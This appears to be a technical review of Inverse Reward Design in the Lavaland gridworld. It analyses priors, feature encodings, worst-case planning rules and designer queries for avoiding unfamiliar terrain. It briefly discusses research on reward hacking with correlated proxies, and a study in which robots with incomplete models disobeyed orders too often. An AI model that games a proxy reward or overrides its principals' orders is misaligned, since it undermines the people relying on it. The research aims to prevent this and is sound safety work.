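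The literal agent in this example values a lava cell at 20. Inference alone, before any cautious planning, lowers the average value to 8.5. A robot that planned on this average would still prefer lava to dirt, which is worth −1, and might cross lava on the way to the target. Worst-case planning with 100 samples would value the lava cell at about −16.5 and the real target still at 20, which fits the experiment's finding that the IRD robots went to such cells less often.

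### How wide is the prior?

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from the Lavaland experiments. Rob knows that each dirt cell gives a reward of -0.1, and he measures all rewards relative to standing on the target. Training has left his belief about the lava weight at its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Route A crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and route B crosses eight dirt cells.

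A robot that averages over the posterior gives lava a value of 0. Route A then scores −0.4 and route B scores −0.8, so the robot crosses the lava. A worst-case planner scores route A using the lowest lava weight among the samples. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws as 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry, the lowest draw is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. Route A then scores about −2.9, and Rob takes route B.

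If the prior's standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the lowest of 100 draws averages about −0.25. Route A then scores −0.65, and the worst-case planner crosses the lava too. Lava is just as new to Rob as before, and the inference and planning rule are the same, so the planner's choice changes only because the prior now gives less probability to very bad terrain.

The number of samples matters as well. With 10 draws, Cook gives a gap of 3.078, so the lowest is on average only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Since the draws are random, Rob's choice can also differ between runs. He goes round the lava whenever at least one sample puts its weight below −0.4, which gives these results:

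| Standard deviation of the lava prior | Number of samples | Average worst-case score of route A | Chance that Rob takes route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −2.9 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 10 | −1.9 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 100 | −0.9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 10 | −0.7 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 100 | −0.65 | 0.3% |

A prior that is too narrow could easily look reasonable. If the familiar terrains carried penalties between 0.1 and 0.3 per cell, someone who expected any unfamiliar terrain to be roughly like them would naturally choose a standard deviation of 0.2. That prior would be too narrow for lava, which is dangerous because it is unlike the familiar terrains.

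Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that IRD can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Avoiding lava on this map requires less. If lava is really worth −50, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives that value almost no probability, but Rob still goes around the lava because −2.5 outweighs four extra dirt cells. If the detour were 40 cells long, the same prior would send him across the lava. The prior's width and the number of samples together determine how long a detour Rob will take to avoid terrain he knows nothing about.

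### Familiar features, new consequences

Rob calculates both a cell's reward and his uncertainty about that reward from the cell's features. Suppose a test map contained a thin crust of dirt over lava that gave the same readings as ordinary dirt. Every posterior sample would assign the crust the same reward as ordinary dirt. Worst-case planning couldn't help Rob avoid the crust, because the samples would disagree no more about it than about solid ground.

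The same limit applies to monitoring software for deployed prediction systems. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) considers how to detect that a risk model is going wrong when the true outcomes aren't available. If the relation between features and outcomes changes but the distribution of the features doesn't, no calculation on the features alone can detect it. In the paper's tests, such changes didn't change any monitoring measure at all. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise limits detection without outcomes to changes that show up in the inputs. Rob has the same problem on the test map, where he sees features but never the true reward.

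The classifier condition comes close to this problem, because a lava cell labelled "dirt" has the same label as real dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the poor result by saying that a linear reward had trouble matching behaviour planned on the labels. Their explanation suggests that Rob still inferred his reward from the raw observations, where lava can look different. If he had used only the labels, a lava cell mislabelled as dirt would have raised no doubt.

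Rob also plans with a world model, including rules of movement, that he assumes is correct. IRD makes him uncertain about reward weights, not about this model. If a patch of grass became so slippery that he would slide off it into a pond, but its features were still those of grass, he would plan to walk across it normally.

Harmless changes can cause the opposite mistake, making Rob too cautious. Suppose he has a feature for fallen leaves that was 0 throughout training, and Alice doesn't care about leaves. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and Rob uses 100 samples, he would on average accept a route of nearly 30 dirt cells to avoid a five-cell route with leaves on one cell.

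## How much does the caution depend on the features chosen?

In the two indicator conditions, the experimenters described terrain with more numbers than Alice needed. They added an entry for lava in one and three readings from a second sensor in the other. A draft of the paper acknowledged in a figure caption that the domains make an "unrealistic assumption".

A small calculation shows what the spare numbers are worth. Suppose Rob has learned exactly how much better or worse each familiar terrain is than the others. If a new terrain's features $\phi_{\text{new}}$ are a mixture of the familiar terrains' features $\phi_k$, in proportions $a_k$ that add up to 1, then for any linear reward

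$$w^\top\phi_{\text{new}} = \sum_k a_k\, w^\top\phi_k$$

and Rob has no doubt about how the new terrain compares with the old ones. The proportions may be negative. With three familiar terrains, these mixtures normally form a flat plane in the space of features.

Rob is uncertain about the new terrain's reward only when the terrain lies off this plane. With an independent normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ on each weight, the precision formula gives the new terrain's reward, relative to the familiar ones, a standard deviation of $s$ times the terrain's distance from the plane. The mean is the reward at the nearest point on the plane. A lava indicator puts lava 1.15 units from the plane, so Rob has ample doubt about its reward.

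### Fifty numbers per cell

The raw-observation condition has no lava indicator, but it describes each cell with 50 numbers, and the average readings for the three familiar terrains define only a plane in that 50-dimensional space. If the average readings for all four terrains were drawn at random from the same symmetric normal distribution, on average 96% of the squared distance between lava and the centre of the familiar terrains would lie off that plane, in directions that don't distinguish the familiar terrains from one another. With three numbers per cell, only a third would.

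Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. They say that rewards that implicitly penalise lava are as likely as the one Alice specified, because both produce the same behaviour in training. This is exactly true only where training routes don't vary at all, so it isn't exactly true for noisy readings, which always vary a little.

Alice intends every dirt cell to have the same value, although the cells' readings vary, so her regression would put weights close to 0 on directions in which her examples differ only by noise. The literal agent uses those weights unchanged, so it would ignore most of what makes lava unusual. Rob instead considers only the behaviour the weights produce, which is nearly the same whether or not they are 0.

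The simulation guarantees that lava looks different because it gives each terrain its own distribution of sensor readings. The diagram in Hadfield-Menell's thesis includes a fourth type, "unk", alongside grass, dirt and target. The experimenters therefore made lava detectable, even though Alice builds no lava detector. Real sensors don't guarantee this, since Alice would choose hers to tell lawns from paths, and one that measured only the height of the ground cover might give the same reading for cooled lava as for dirt.

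An earlier chapter of the thesis gives a theoretical reason for wanting the extra dimensions by showing that optimising a fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences can leave them arbitrarily worse off. Hadfield-Menell presents Lavaland as a way around that chapter's assumptions, because Rob holds a distribution over rewards in a larger space than the one Alice had in mind. But the larger space has to contain whatever she left out, and in Lavaland the experimenters made sure it did.

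### What the classifier throws away

A simple example shows how the literal agent gets into trouble in the classifier condition, where the classifier has to label lava as dirt, grass or target. If a map had ten lava cells, and each had an independent 10% chance of being labeled "target", there would be a 65% chance of at least one false target. The agent would then go to the closest target, real or false.

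The IRD robot has trouble because Alice's proxy applies to labels, while Rob looks for a linear reward on the raw observations. The labels turn smoothly varying readings into steps, which a linear function may be unable to copy. For example, a single reading might average 0 on grass, 5 on the target and 10 on dirt. A reward based on the classifier's labels can easily be highest in the middle range, but a linear reward can't be, because it can only rise or fall across the whole range.

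With 50 readings, Rob can probably find weights that give the right average reward for each terrain, but they will still give some individual cells the wrong reward. Under the labels, every dirt cell is worth exactly 0.1. If a linear reward made dirt cells vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the totals for ten-cell dirt routes would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. Rob's model would then predict preferences between routes that have equal reward under the labels.

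Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the inference has to find a linear reward that matches the behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward is. Finding a match is much easier with raw observations, because Alice's proxy is linear in them. They don't explain how the poor match led Rob onto the lava. He may have had too few good samples or become confident in the wrong weights.

An experiment by Mindermann and colleagues makes the second possibility plausible. They set a true reward that included hundreds of interactions between features, then ran the inference on the false assumption that it was linear. The posterior became narrow, but the robot did badly in new environments. The robot planned using the posterior mean, so the test doesn't show what a worst-case planner would have done. Still, a worst-case planner relies on differences between its samples, and samples from a narrow posterior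 differ little.

Rob could avoid the mismatch by using the classifier's three labels as his features. A linear reward on the labels would fit Alice's proxy perfectly, but lava would no longer have unfamiliar features. A lava cell labeled "dirt" or "target" would have exactly the same features as a real dirt or target cell. Every posterior sample would therefore give it the same reward as the real cell, and the worst-case planner would go to lava labeled "target", just as the literal agent does.

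Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its final choice wouldn't help. If it gave a lava cell a 40% chance of being dirt, 30% grass and 30% target, the cell would still lie on the plane of familiar terrains, because the probabilities add up to 1. Rob would be certain that its reward was 0.28, which is higher than dirt's. A fourth label for "none of these" would make him uncertain again, but it would be equivalent to the lava indicator, and somebody would have to build a detector for it.

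A good terrain classifier discards information that doesn't help it separate dirt, grass and target, but that information is likely to be what makes lava stand out. Features from a trained neural network can lose the same information, and the loss is harder to notice.

### Terrain as colour

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its RGB value (the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour), which would probably leave every reward in the prior far from the true one. They give no figures, so the colours below are invented, but the rewards for the familiar terrains are Alice's.

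| Terrain | Red | Green | Blue | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt (brown) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grass (green) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Target (yellow) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lava (red) | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |

Grass contains only green, so the weight on green must be −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. To match Alice's rewards for the target and dirt, the weight on red must then be 1.33 and the weight on blue −2.83. Lava is pure red, so its reward is 1.33, higher than the target's. Therefore, no linear reward on these colours can match Alice's values for dirt, grass and target and also penalise lava.

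If Alice fitted her proxy to these values with a regression that had no constant term, the literal agent would head for the lava. Rob is a little better off, because training teaches him only the differences between the familiar terrains' rewards, which leaves one combination of the weights undetermined. For example, if dirt, grass and target were all worth 1 more than in the table, the weights that fit them would give lava a value of 0.67, below all three.

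With the RGB encoding, $s = 1$, and dirt held at 0.1 for comparison, Rob's mean for lava would be 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.41. With an indicator for each of the four terrains and the same prior, the standard deviation would be 1.15. The RGB encoding therefore weakens Rob's caution but doesn't remove it, since a worst-case planner with 100 samples would value lava at about −0.9 and still make a modest detour.

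Red lava is a lucky case, because pure red lies some way off the plane of the three familiar colours. A swamp with the colour (0.5, 0.8, 0), halfway between grass and target, would lie exactly on it. Rob would value the swamp at 0.4, the average of −0.2 and 1, and would prefer it to dirt. Neither more samples nor a wider prior would help, because every linear reward that fits the differences between the familiar terrains values the swamp halfway between grass and target.

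### The units of a feature

Even a dedicated lava indicator makes Rob cautious only if its value on lava is large enough. In the earlier choice between one lava cell with four dirt cells and a detour of eight dirt cells, Rob almost always took the detour with a prior standard deviation of 1 on the lava weight and 100 samples. If the indicator were 0.1 on lava instead of 1, the same prior would give a lava cell's reward a standard deviation of only 0.1. This is equivalent to the narrow prior in the earlier example, so the chance of a detour would fall to 0.3%.

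The units of familiar features matter much less. If the grass indicator were also 0.1, Rob could learn a weight ten times as large and give grass the same reward as before. Training can't correct the lava weight this way, so the choice of units matters most where he has no evidence.

The scale of a feature can be arbitrary. Software commonly records the amount of red in a colour either from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. If the prior on the weights stayed the same, switching to the larger scale would multiply Rob's uncertainty about red lava by 255, and he would take enormous detours to avoid it. Using an independent prior with the same width for every weight, though it looks neutral, means assuming how much each feature could matter in arbitrarily chosen units.

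A fixed limit on the weights has the same effect. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should resolve doubt about particular features, limits the sum of the squared weights to 1. If the weights on familiar terrains accounted for 0.64 of that total, the lowest possible lava weight would be −0.6. If the lava indicator read 0.1, the value of a lava cell could then be no lower than −0.06 in any sample.

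The problem of units also affects attempts to detect which features a teacher has neglected. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look at how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. Their method treats the steady cup angle as a sign that the teacher was paying attention to it, and the varying distance as a reason to ask the teacher about the laptop. Because the amount of variation also depends on a feature's natural scale, the method first simulates robots that do and don't take the feature into account, to learn how much variation to expect in each case.

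The method would need care with lava, because a lava indicator that was always 0 would vary less than any other feature even though Alice had paid it no attention. Merker and colleagues recognise that a training environment can hold a feature constant, but you can't tell from low variation alone whether the teacher controlled the feature or never had the chance to vary it. Rob's inference avoids this confusion because it compares the chosen route with the other available routes.

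### When the true reward is missing

A linear reward can also misjudge a new combination of familiar features. Suppose the training map has ordinary ground, wet ground and freezing ground, with rewards of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2 per cell, and the test map has ground that is both wet and freezing. If Rob has one feature for wetness and another for cold, he adds the two small penalties to the reward for ordinary ground and values the new cells at −0.3, with no uncertainty. The new cells are ice, and he walks onto them because of the same kind of reasoning that let him cross shaded dirt safely in an earlier example.

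A third feature, equal to wetness times cold, would solve the problem. It would be 0 throughout training and 1 on the ice, so it would work like a lava indicator. Mindermann and colleagues showed that a robot can consider rewards with such products even if the designer writes only linear ones, because the inference depends on the behaviour a proxy reward produces, not on the proxy's form. When they included these products, questions about linear rewards were enough to infer the more complicated true reward well, although the designer answering them was simulated.

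Adding products could also make a worst-case planner avoid harmless ground, because 50 raw readings have 1,225 pairwise products and many of them could take unusual values there.

Too many features may still be a safer mistake than too few. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to obey. A robot whose model lacked features the person cared about became overconfident and disobeyed too often. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, and it still earned more reward than one that always obeyed. Hadfield-Menell adds in his thesis that more orders can't fix an incomplete model, because the robot's chance of acting badly stays above zero however long it learns.

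Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that it lacks features. A robot that plans with the weights that best explain its orders should almost always obey the first order, so refusing it suggests that the robot's model is faulty. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot instead estimates $\beta$ from how well its current features explain a person's input, and a low estimate prompts it to learn a new feature. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) uses a similar estimate to make a robot learn less from corrections that it can't explain.

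Estimating $\beta$ might have helped in the classifier condition. A poor fit between the labelled behaviour and every linear reward would have lowered the estimate and left the posterior wider. Estimating $\beta$ wouldn't help with the colours in the table, because a linear reward fits the three familiar terrains perfectly. The problem doesn't show until the lava appears, when Alice is no longer giving input.

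People can also teach a robot the missing feature. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, someone might guide the robot from above a laptop to positions farther away, to show that it should keep its distance. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses changes to the surroundings while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the object that moved can explain the correction. Both methods need a person who has noticed the object, and Alice hasn't.

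Much recent work takes the candidate features as given. Merker and colleagues and *Asking Smarter Questions* both use linear rewards and assume a set of features that people might write by hand or a large language model might suggest. A language model could well list hazards that Alice forgot. But Merker and colleagues also have a language model judge which features matter for the task, and it could drop a hazard that seemed irrelevant to crossing a lawn.

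### Less tidy sensors and less tidy designers

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, reviewed IRD in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that year's NIPS conference. She pointed out that the sensor result depends on noticing when features that agreed in training no longer agree, and that this might be much harder in a complex environment.

Lavaland's sensors make this easy because they always agree until the test. Suppose two sensors had instead disagreed at random about the target on 1% of training cells. On ten-cell routes, the difference between their target counts would have a variance of about 0.1. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 100$, Rob would keep only about 40% of his original doubt about which sensor's target reading to trust. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, he would keep less than 5%. Mindermann and colleagues warn that overestimating the designer's accuracy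 can lead to overfitting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that they use one fairly simple model of designer error, which implicitly treats errors as independent, and that real designers may be biased in a consistent direction. If Alice judged training runs from a video that didn't show the damage to the lawn, she would regularly set the grass penalty too low. Rob would then learn the wrong penalty, and a higher $\beta$ would make him more certain of it. Worst-case planning wouldn't protect the lawn, because his samples would share the same error.

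*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) considers designers who corrupt individual weights or get the trade-offs between features wrong. If one engineer penalised grass twice as heavily as dirt and another six times as heavily, the paper's criteria would require the posterior to cover every ratio in between. Rob would then have reason to be careful on the grass, but in Lavaland he gets only one proxy, from Alice.

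## How much of the avoidance comes from the planning rule, and what does it cost?

When the prior is centred on zero, Rob's doubt about lava makes him go around it only because he plans for the worst case. A planner that averaged over the posterior would still take the shortcut through the lava.

"Worst case" can mean several things, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried six variants before the full experiment, combining two ways of taking the worst case with three choices of what to count as zero reward.

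### Once per route or once per step

Both rules start from a set of posterior samples $w_i$. The first finds the lowest total that any one sample gives to the whole route:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

The second finds the lowest value of each step separately and adds these up:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s_t\in\xi} \min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

Hadfield-Menell relates taking the minimum over samples to value at risk, which is a low percentile of the possible outcomes. The number of samples sets the percentile. On average, about 9% of the distribution lies below the lowest of 10 samples, and about 1% below the lowest of 100.

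The per-step rule is more pessimistic than the per-route rule because it can use a different sample at every step. It is also easier to compute. Taking each cell's lowest value across the samples gives another reward function, so an ordinary planner can handle it. The per-route rule doesn't break down into a reward for each cell, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a linear programming method for solving it.

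The per-route and per-step rules agree if Rob is unsure only of the lava weight, but they can disagree if he is unsure of two weights. Suppose a map has both lava and swamp, neither of which appeared in training, and Rob has two samples. Lava is worth −10 and swamp +10 in one sample, and the values are reversed in the other. A short route over one cell of each totals 0 in both samples, while a detour over eight dirt cells at −1 each totals −8. Under the per-route rule, Rob takes the short route. The per-step rule counts each cell at its worst value, so the short route scores −20 and Rob takes the detour.

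Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step rule "substantially more robust", and this choice made the biggest difference in their comparison. They attribute this to having only a limited set of approximate samples. The per-step rule works if one sample gives lava a low reward and another gives swamp a low reward. The per-route rule needs a single sample that gives every terrain a low reward, and such samples are rare. Among 100 samples with independent weights, there is a 99% chance that at least one falls in the worst 5% for a given terrain, but only a 22% chance that at least one does so for both of two given terrains, and about a 1% chance for all of three.

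They offer this as a hypothesis, and it is consistent with the arithmetic. The vertical axis of this comparison's chart runs to 0.8, twice as high as the axis for the final results with terrain indicators. Some of the rejected variants may therefore have touched lava more often than the literal agent, even though they used the same kind of inference.

The per-step rule is robust because it ignores how the weights are related, but sometimes Rob knows that relationship. For the two sensors, the target weights add up to 20 and the grass weights add up to −3. One lava cell reads as target on sensor one and grass on sensor two. If another cell gave the opposite readings, Rob wouldn't know what either cell was worth, but together they would be worth 17 in every sample. The per-route rule would correctly value the pair at 17, while the per-step rule, with 100 samples and the wide prior used before,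 would value each cell at about −16.5 and the pair at about −33.

Noisy readings cause a milder version of the same problem on familiar ground. If Rob's posterior had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the reward of each dirt cell, with roughly independent errors, the per-step rule would take about 0.125 off every cell. A ten-cell dirt route whose real value to Alice is 1 would lose 1.25, so a long detour over well-known dirt can look bad too. The per-route rule would take only about 0.4 off the same route, because errors in different cells partly cancel.

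Under the per-route rule, the best policy can be to act at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning against the least favourable model, gives an example with two actions where the worst-case return is proportional to $\min\{x, 1-x\}$, and $x$ is the probability of taking the first action. The worst-case return is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if it chooses between the two with equal probability. The introduction also shows that the best worst-case policy can depend on where the agent starts. A robot that planned for the worst case over whole routes might therefore do best by choosing its terrain at random, though few designers would consider that cautious. The per-step rule avoids this because it reduces to a single reward function.

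### What should count as zero?

A worst-case planner compares scores across samples, but training determines only how options compare within a sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. To put numbers on it, suppose $a_1$ scores three points above $a_2$ in one sample and one point below it in another. If the features are coded so that $a_2$ is all zeros, $a_2$ scores 0 in both samples and $a_1$ scores −1 at worst, so the robot takes $a_2$. If someone shifts the features so that $a_1$ is all zeros, $a_1$ scores 0 in both samples and $a_2$ scores −3 at worst, so the robot takes $a_1$.

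The planner chooses the action coded as zero unless the other action scores higher in every sample. A planner that averages over the samples doesn't have this problem, because the shift adds the same amount to both actions.

In Lavaland, an arbitrary zero point for the rewards could even send Rob into the lava. Suppose he has two ten-cell routes, one all dirt and the other with a single lava cell and nine of dirt. In sample A, dirt is worth −10 and lava −5. In sample B, dirt is worth −1 and lava −50. The dirt route's lowest total is −100 and the lava route's is −95, so Rob crosses the lava because that route has the better worst case. Both lowest totals come from sample A, but only because its rewards have a low overall level, which training can't rule out. If Rob instead measures both routes against ten cells of dirt, the dirt route scores 0 in each sample and the lava route scores −49 at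 worst, so he stays on the dirt.

The remedy is to give each sample its own offset $c_i$, so that all samples agree on the value of some reference point:

$$\max_\xi\, \min_i\, \left(w_i^\top\phi(\xi) - c_i\right)$$

Hadfield-Menell says in his thesis that perfect inference would make this unnecessary, because the symmetries in the posterior would cancel out. That seems too hopeful, because in the example with two actions, the choice depends on the coding even if the two samples are the entire posterior.

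The researchers tried three reference points, the simplest of which is the initial state. Setting its features to zero makes staying put score 0 in every sample, so Rob tends to stay there when very unsure about everything else. This is a sensible default for a robot that can safely wait for help.

Another option is the log of the normalising constant from the maximum entropy model, $c_i = \log\int_\xi \exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$. Subtracting it turns a route's score into the log probability that someone with weights $w_i$ would take it. Rob then looks for a route that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every sample, so the choice adjusts for how much reward the map offers.

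Applied to whole routes, this reference point makes Rob cross the lava on the map from the first example. The dirt route there earns 12, while the lava route earns −83 if a lava cell is worth −50 and +117 if it is worth +50. If these are the only two routes, the offset in each sample is almost exactly the reward of the better one. With the offset subtracted, the lava route scores −95 at worst. The dirt route scores −105 at worst, because it earns 105 less than the lava route when lava is worth +50.

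The third option is the average feature counts that the proxy produced in training, $c_i = w_i^\top\tilde\phi$. This option performed best, so the full experiment presumably combined it with the per-step rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it worked because the training and test maps were so similar that Rob could usually find a route like the ones he knew. They expect the best option to depend on the situation.

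With this reference point, a route with the same feature counts as in training scores 0 in every sample, while any other route is judged by its score in the least favourable sample. Part of Rob's caution is therefore a tendency to repeat what he did in training. Hadfield-Menell compares this to falling back on a form of imitation learning.

The pull toward training behavior helps Rob avoid lava, which was absent from training, but it can also preserve habits. Suppose his training route crossed two grass cells and six dirt cells, and he isn't sure whether grass is worse than dirt. On the test map, he can take a route with the same counts or one with eight dirt cells. Measured against the training counts, the route with grass is the safe one, so the per-route rule picks it. If he started on dirt and used the initial state as the reference point, the all-dirt route would be the safe one.

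Recent work makes the connection between worst-case planning and familiar behaviour explicit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy has a correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the states that some reference policy visits. Their agent plans for the worst reward that satisfies this condition. They solve for that reward and find that, apart from constants, the agent should maximise

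$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r] \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r]^2}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The distributions $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ describe how the agent and the reference policy divide their time between states and actions, and the $\chi^2$ term grows as they diverge. If the agent spends a tenth of its time on terrain where the reference policy spends a hundredth, that terrain adds 0.81 to the term. If the reference policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time there, it adds about 100.

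The worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad in places the reference policy never goes, so no shortcut could justify going there. Rob's prior, by contrast, puts some limit on how bad lava can be in his samples. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' agents got higher worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but relies on a single fixed proxy.

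In that analysis, planning for the worst reward is nearly equivalent to staying close to old behaviour. A robot told to keep its feature counts close to those from training might therefore have done about as well as Rob on the Lavaland maps without inferring any rewards, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test one.

### Lava or gold

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it makes Rob avoid good surprises as readily as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of "a giant pot of gold". Krakovna's review for the Future of Life Institute also warned that the robot might avoid anything new, "whether it be lava or gold". She hoped to see methods for safe exploration.

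The reward lost to avoidance is easy to estimate in a small case. Rob's earlier choice was between a path with one unknown cell and four dirt cells and a detour of eight dirt cells. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and 100 samples, Rob almost always took the detour. If new terrains followed that prior, crossing the unknown cell would be the better choice about 66% of the time and would earn 0.4 more reward on average than the detour.

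Avoiding the unknown cell makes sense if the prior understates how harmful bad terrain can be, or if some losses are permanent. A robot that melts can't try again, but gold it walked past today may still be there tomorrow. Both assumptions are reasonable for lava, but Rob's model includes neither. It weighs points lost and gained equally, and every run has a fixed length. If Alice replaced the target with one of a different colour, Rob could be just as wary of the new target.

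Exploration alone wouldn't solve this. Rob never observes his true reward, so he could stand on the gold and still not know that Alice wanted it.

One alternative is to count missed opportunities, such as uncollected gold, as losses. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider all the rewards that fit the available feedback and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. For planning, that loss is regret, the difference between the best route's reward and the chosen route's reward. Regret doesn't need a separate reference point, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the difference unchanged.

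On the map with lava worth −50 or +50 a cell, though, minimising the worst regret gives nearly the same numbers as the log normaliser did. The lava route's worst regret is 95 and the dirt route's is 105, so Rob crosses the lava. A rule that gives weight to possible gold can't also avoid lava reliably when Rob has no idea which of the two he is looking at, because crossing lava and missing gold are both large errors.

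Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback. If it is too high, they suggest collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. Even if Rob could choose between the two routes by flipping a weighted coin, his worst expected regret would be about 50, four times what the dirt route earns. That would be a good reason to stop and ask. Their algorithm estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another and doesn't plan routes, so this use of the measure is still untested in anything like Lavaland.

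### Getting more information from the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to dealing with misspecified rewards. In active IRD, the method of Mindermann and colleagues, the designer answers such questions by choosing between a few reward functions at a time. A finished proxy shows only which behaviour she considers best, while small comparisons can also show how she ranks the others. With five possible rewards, picking the best has five possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs can produce any of 120 complete rankings.

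In the flight-shopping example, the assistant offers Alice two rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight. In simulations with flights and with a 10×10 grid of hot and cold objects, the researchers drew the designer's answers from the IRD model itself. After as few as five questions, each offering a small set of rewards, the robot did better in new environments than with ordinary IRD.

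This works for overnight flights because the training set contained some. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training, and they give Lavaland as an example. Even if a question let Alice set the lava weight directly and she chose −50, the inference would use only the resulting behaviour on the training map, so the number itself would add no information. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to get round this by designing new environments to ask about.

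A designer can also cover more terrain from the start if she doesn't have to make one reward work everywhere. In independent reward design, the method of *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, she writes a separate proxy for each training map, and the robot multiplies the proxies' likelihoods to get one posterior. The robot can then compare terrains that never appear on the same map. If the proxy for one map shows how she trades off dirt against grass, and the proxy for another shows how she trades off grass against lava, the robot can work out how she would trade off dirt against lava.

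Thirty people recruited online tried this on five maps. The maps had five types of terrain between them, but no single map contained all five. The researchers showed participants the desired route on each map and asked them to reproduce it by adjusting the weights with sliders. Participants finished faster when they worked on one map at a time than when they designed one reward for all five maps, and the resulting rewards led to lower regret on new maps. Designing separately still led to lower regret when the researchers applied IRD to the joint reward as well. Participants also found the separate task much easier, rating its ease 5.49 on average, against 2.35 for the joint task.

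Further tests suggested that the method helps most when each map contains three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs are trivial, and with all five, each map is as hard as the joint problem. Because the researchers supplied the routes, the study doesn't show whether people would think of the right maps themselves. Someone who has forgotten about lava won't draw it on any of five maps, and planning on the posterior mean doesn't protect against a terrain missing from every map.

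The remaining option is to ask the designer about the environments the robot encounters. In risk-averse batch active IRD, Liampas collects these test environments into batches and has the designer say which of several candidate rewards works best in each. Some of these environments now contain lava, so the answers give information about it. In the example with two routes, if lava is worth −50 a cell, a reward that sends Rob around it is worth 95 points more to Alice than one that sends him across. Even with $\beta$ as low as 0.1, she would be about 13,000 times as likely to choose the first, so a single answer would practically settle whether the new terrain is lava or gold.

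Liampas tested the method on 12×12 grids with walls and goal cells. One experiment resembled Lavaland in holding some features at 0 in the early batches and letting them vary in later ones. It used six batches of five environments, and the designer answered two questions per batch, separately for each environment. The robot reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the beginning. A program with access to the true reward supplied the answers. A person might find the questions harder to answer, since comparing rewards means picturing what each would make the robot do.

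While the robot was learning, it planned cautiously. Liampas compared two ways of doing so, both applied to each step. One takes the worst of 10 or 100 samples. The other takes a state's average reward and subtracts the variance multiplied by 1 or 100. Subtracting the variance with a multiplier of 1 gave the best combination of low regret and predictable rewards.

That result may reflect the strength of the penalty more than its form. If a cell's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting the variance once lowers the cell's value by 0.25. Taking the worst of 10 samples lowers it by about 0.8, taking the worst of 100 lowers it by about 1.25, and subtracting the variance 100 times lowers it by 25. The winning rule, subtracting the variance once, is the mildest of the four for any standard deviation below about 1.5. That would help to explain its low regret, but not why the rewards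 were also more predictable. The variance penalty also depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward would quadruple the variance but only double the average.

All these rules can lead to what Liampas calls "blindness to success", in which the robot gives certainty so much weight that it ignores its goal and stays in states it rates as safe. In some of the illustrated runs, it hardly left the area around its starting cell. Liampas also raises the more worrying possibility that a large enough penalty could make a robot choose an action certain to be harmful over a useful one whose reward is uncertain.

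Questions reduce this problem by shrinking the uncertainty that the planner penalises, and in these experiments the cautious robot's losses fell sharply once the answers had nearly determined the reward. But the robot can ask about new environments only after it has encountered a full batch of them, so on the first map with lava, Rob would still have only his prior and his planning rule.

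## Did later experiments with labelled terrain find the same avoidance?

Three research groups have since tested robots in roughly Rob's position, facing unfamiliar ground with nobody to ask. The cautious robots spent less time on the new ground than the incautious ones, and usually avoided it entirely. In these experiments, the teachers gave demonstrations instead of writing a reward.

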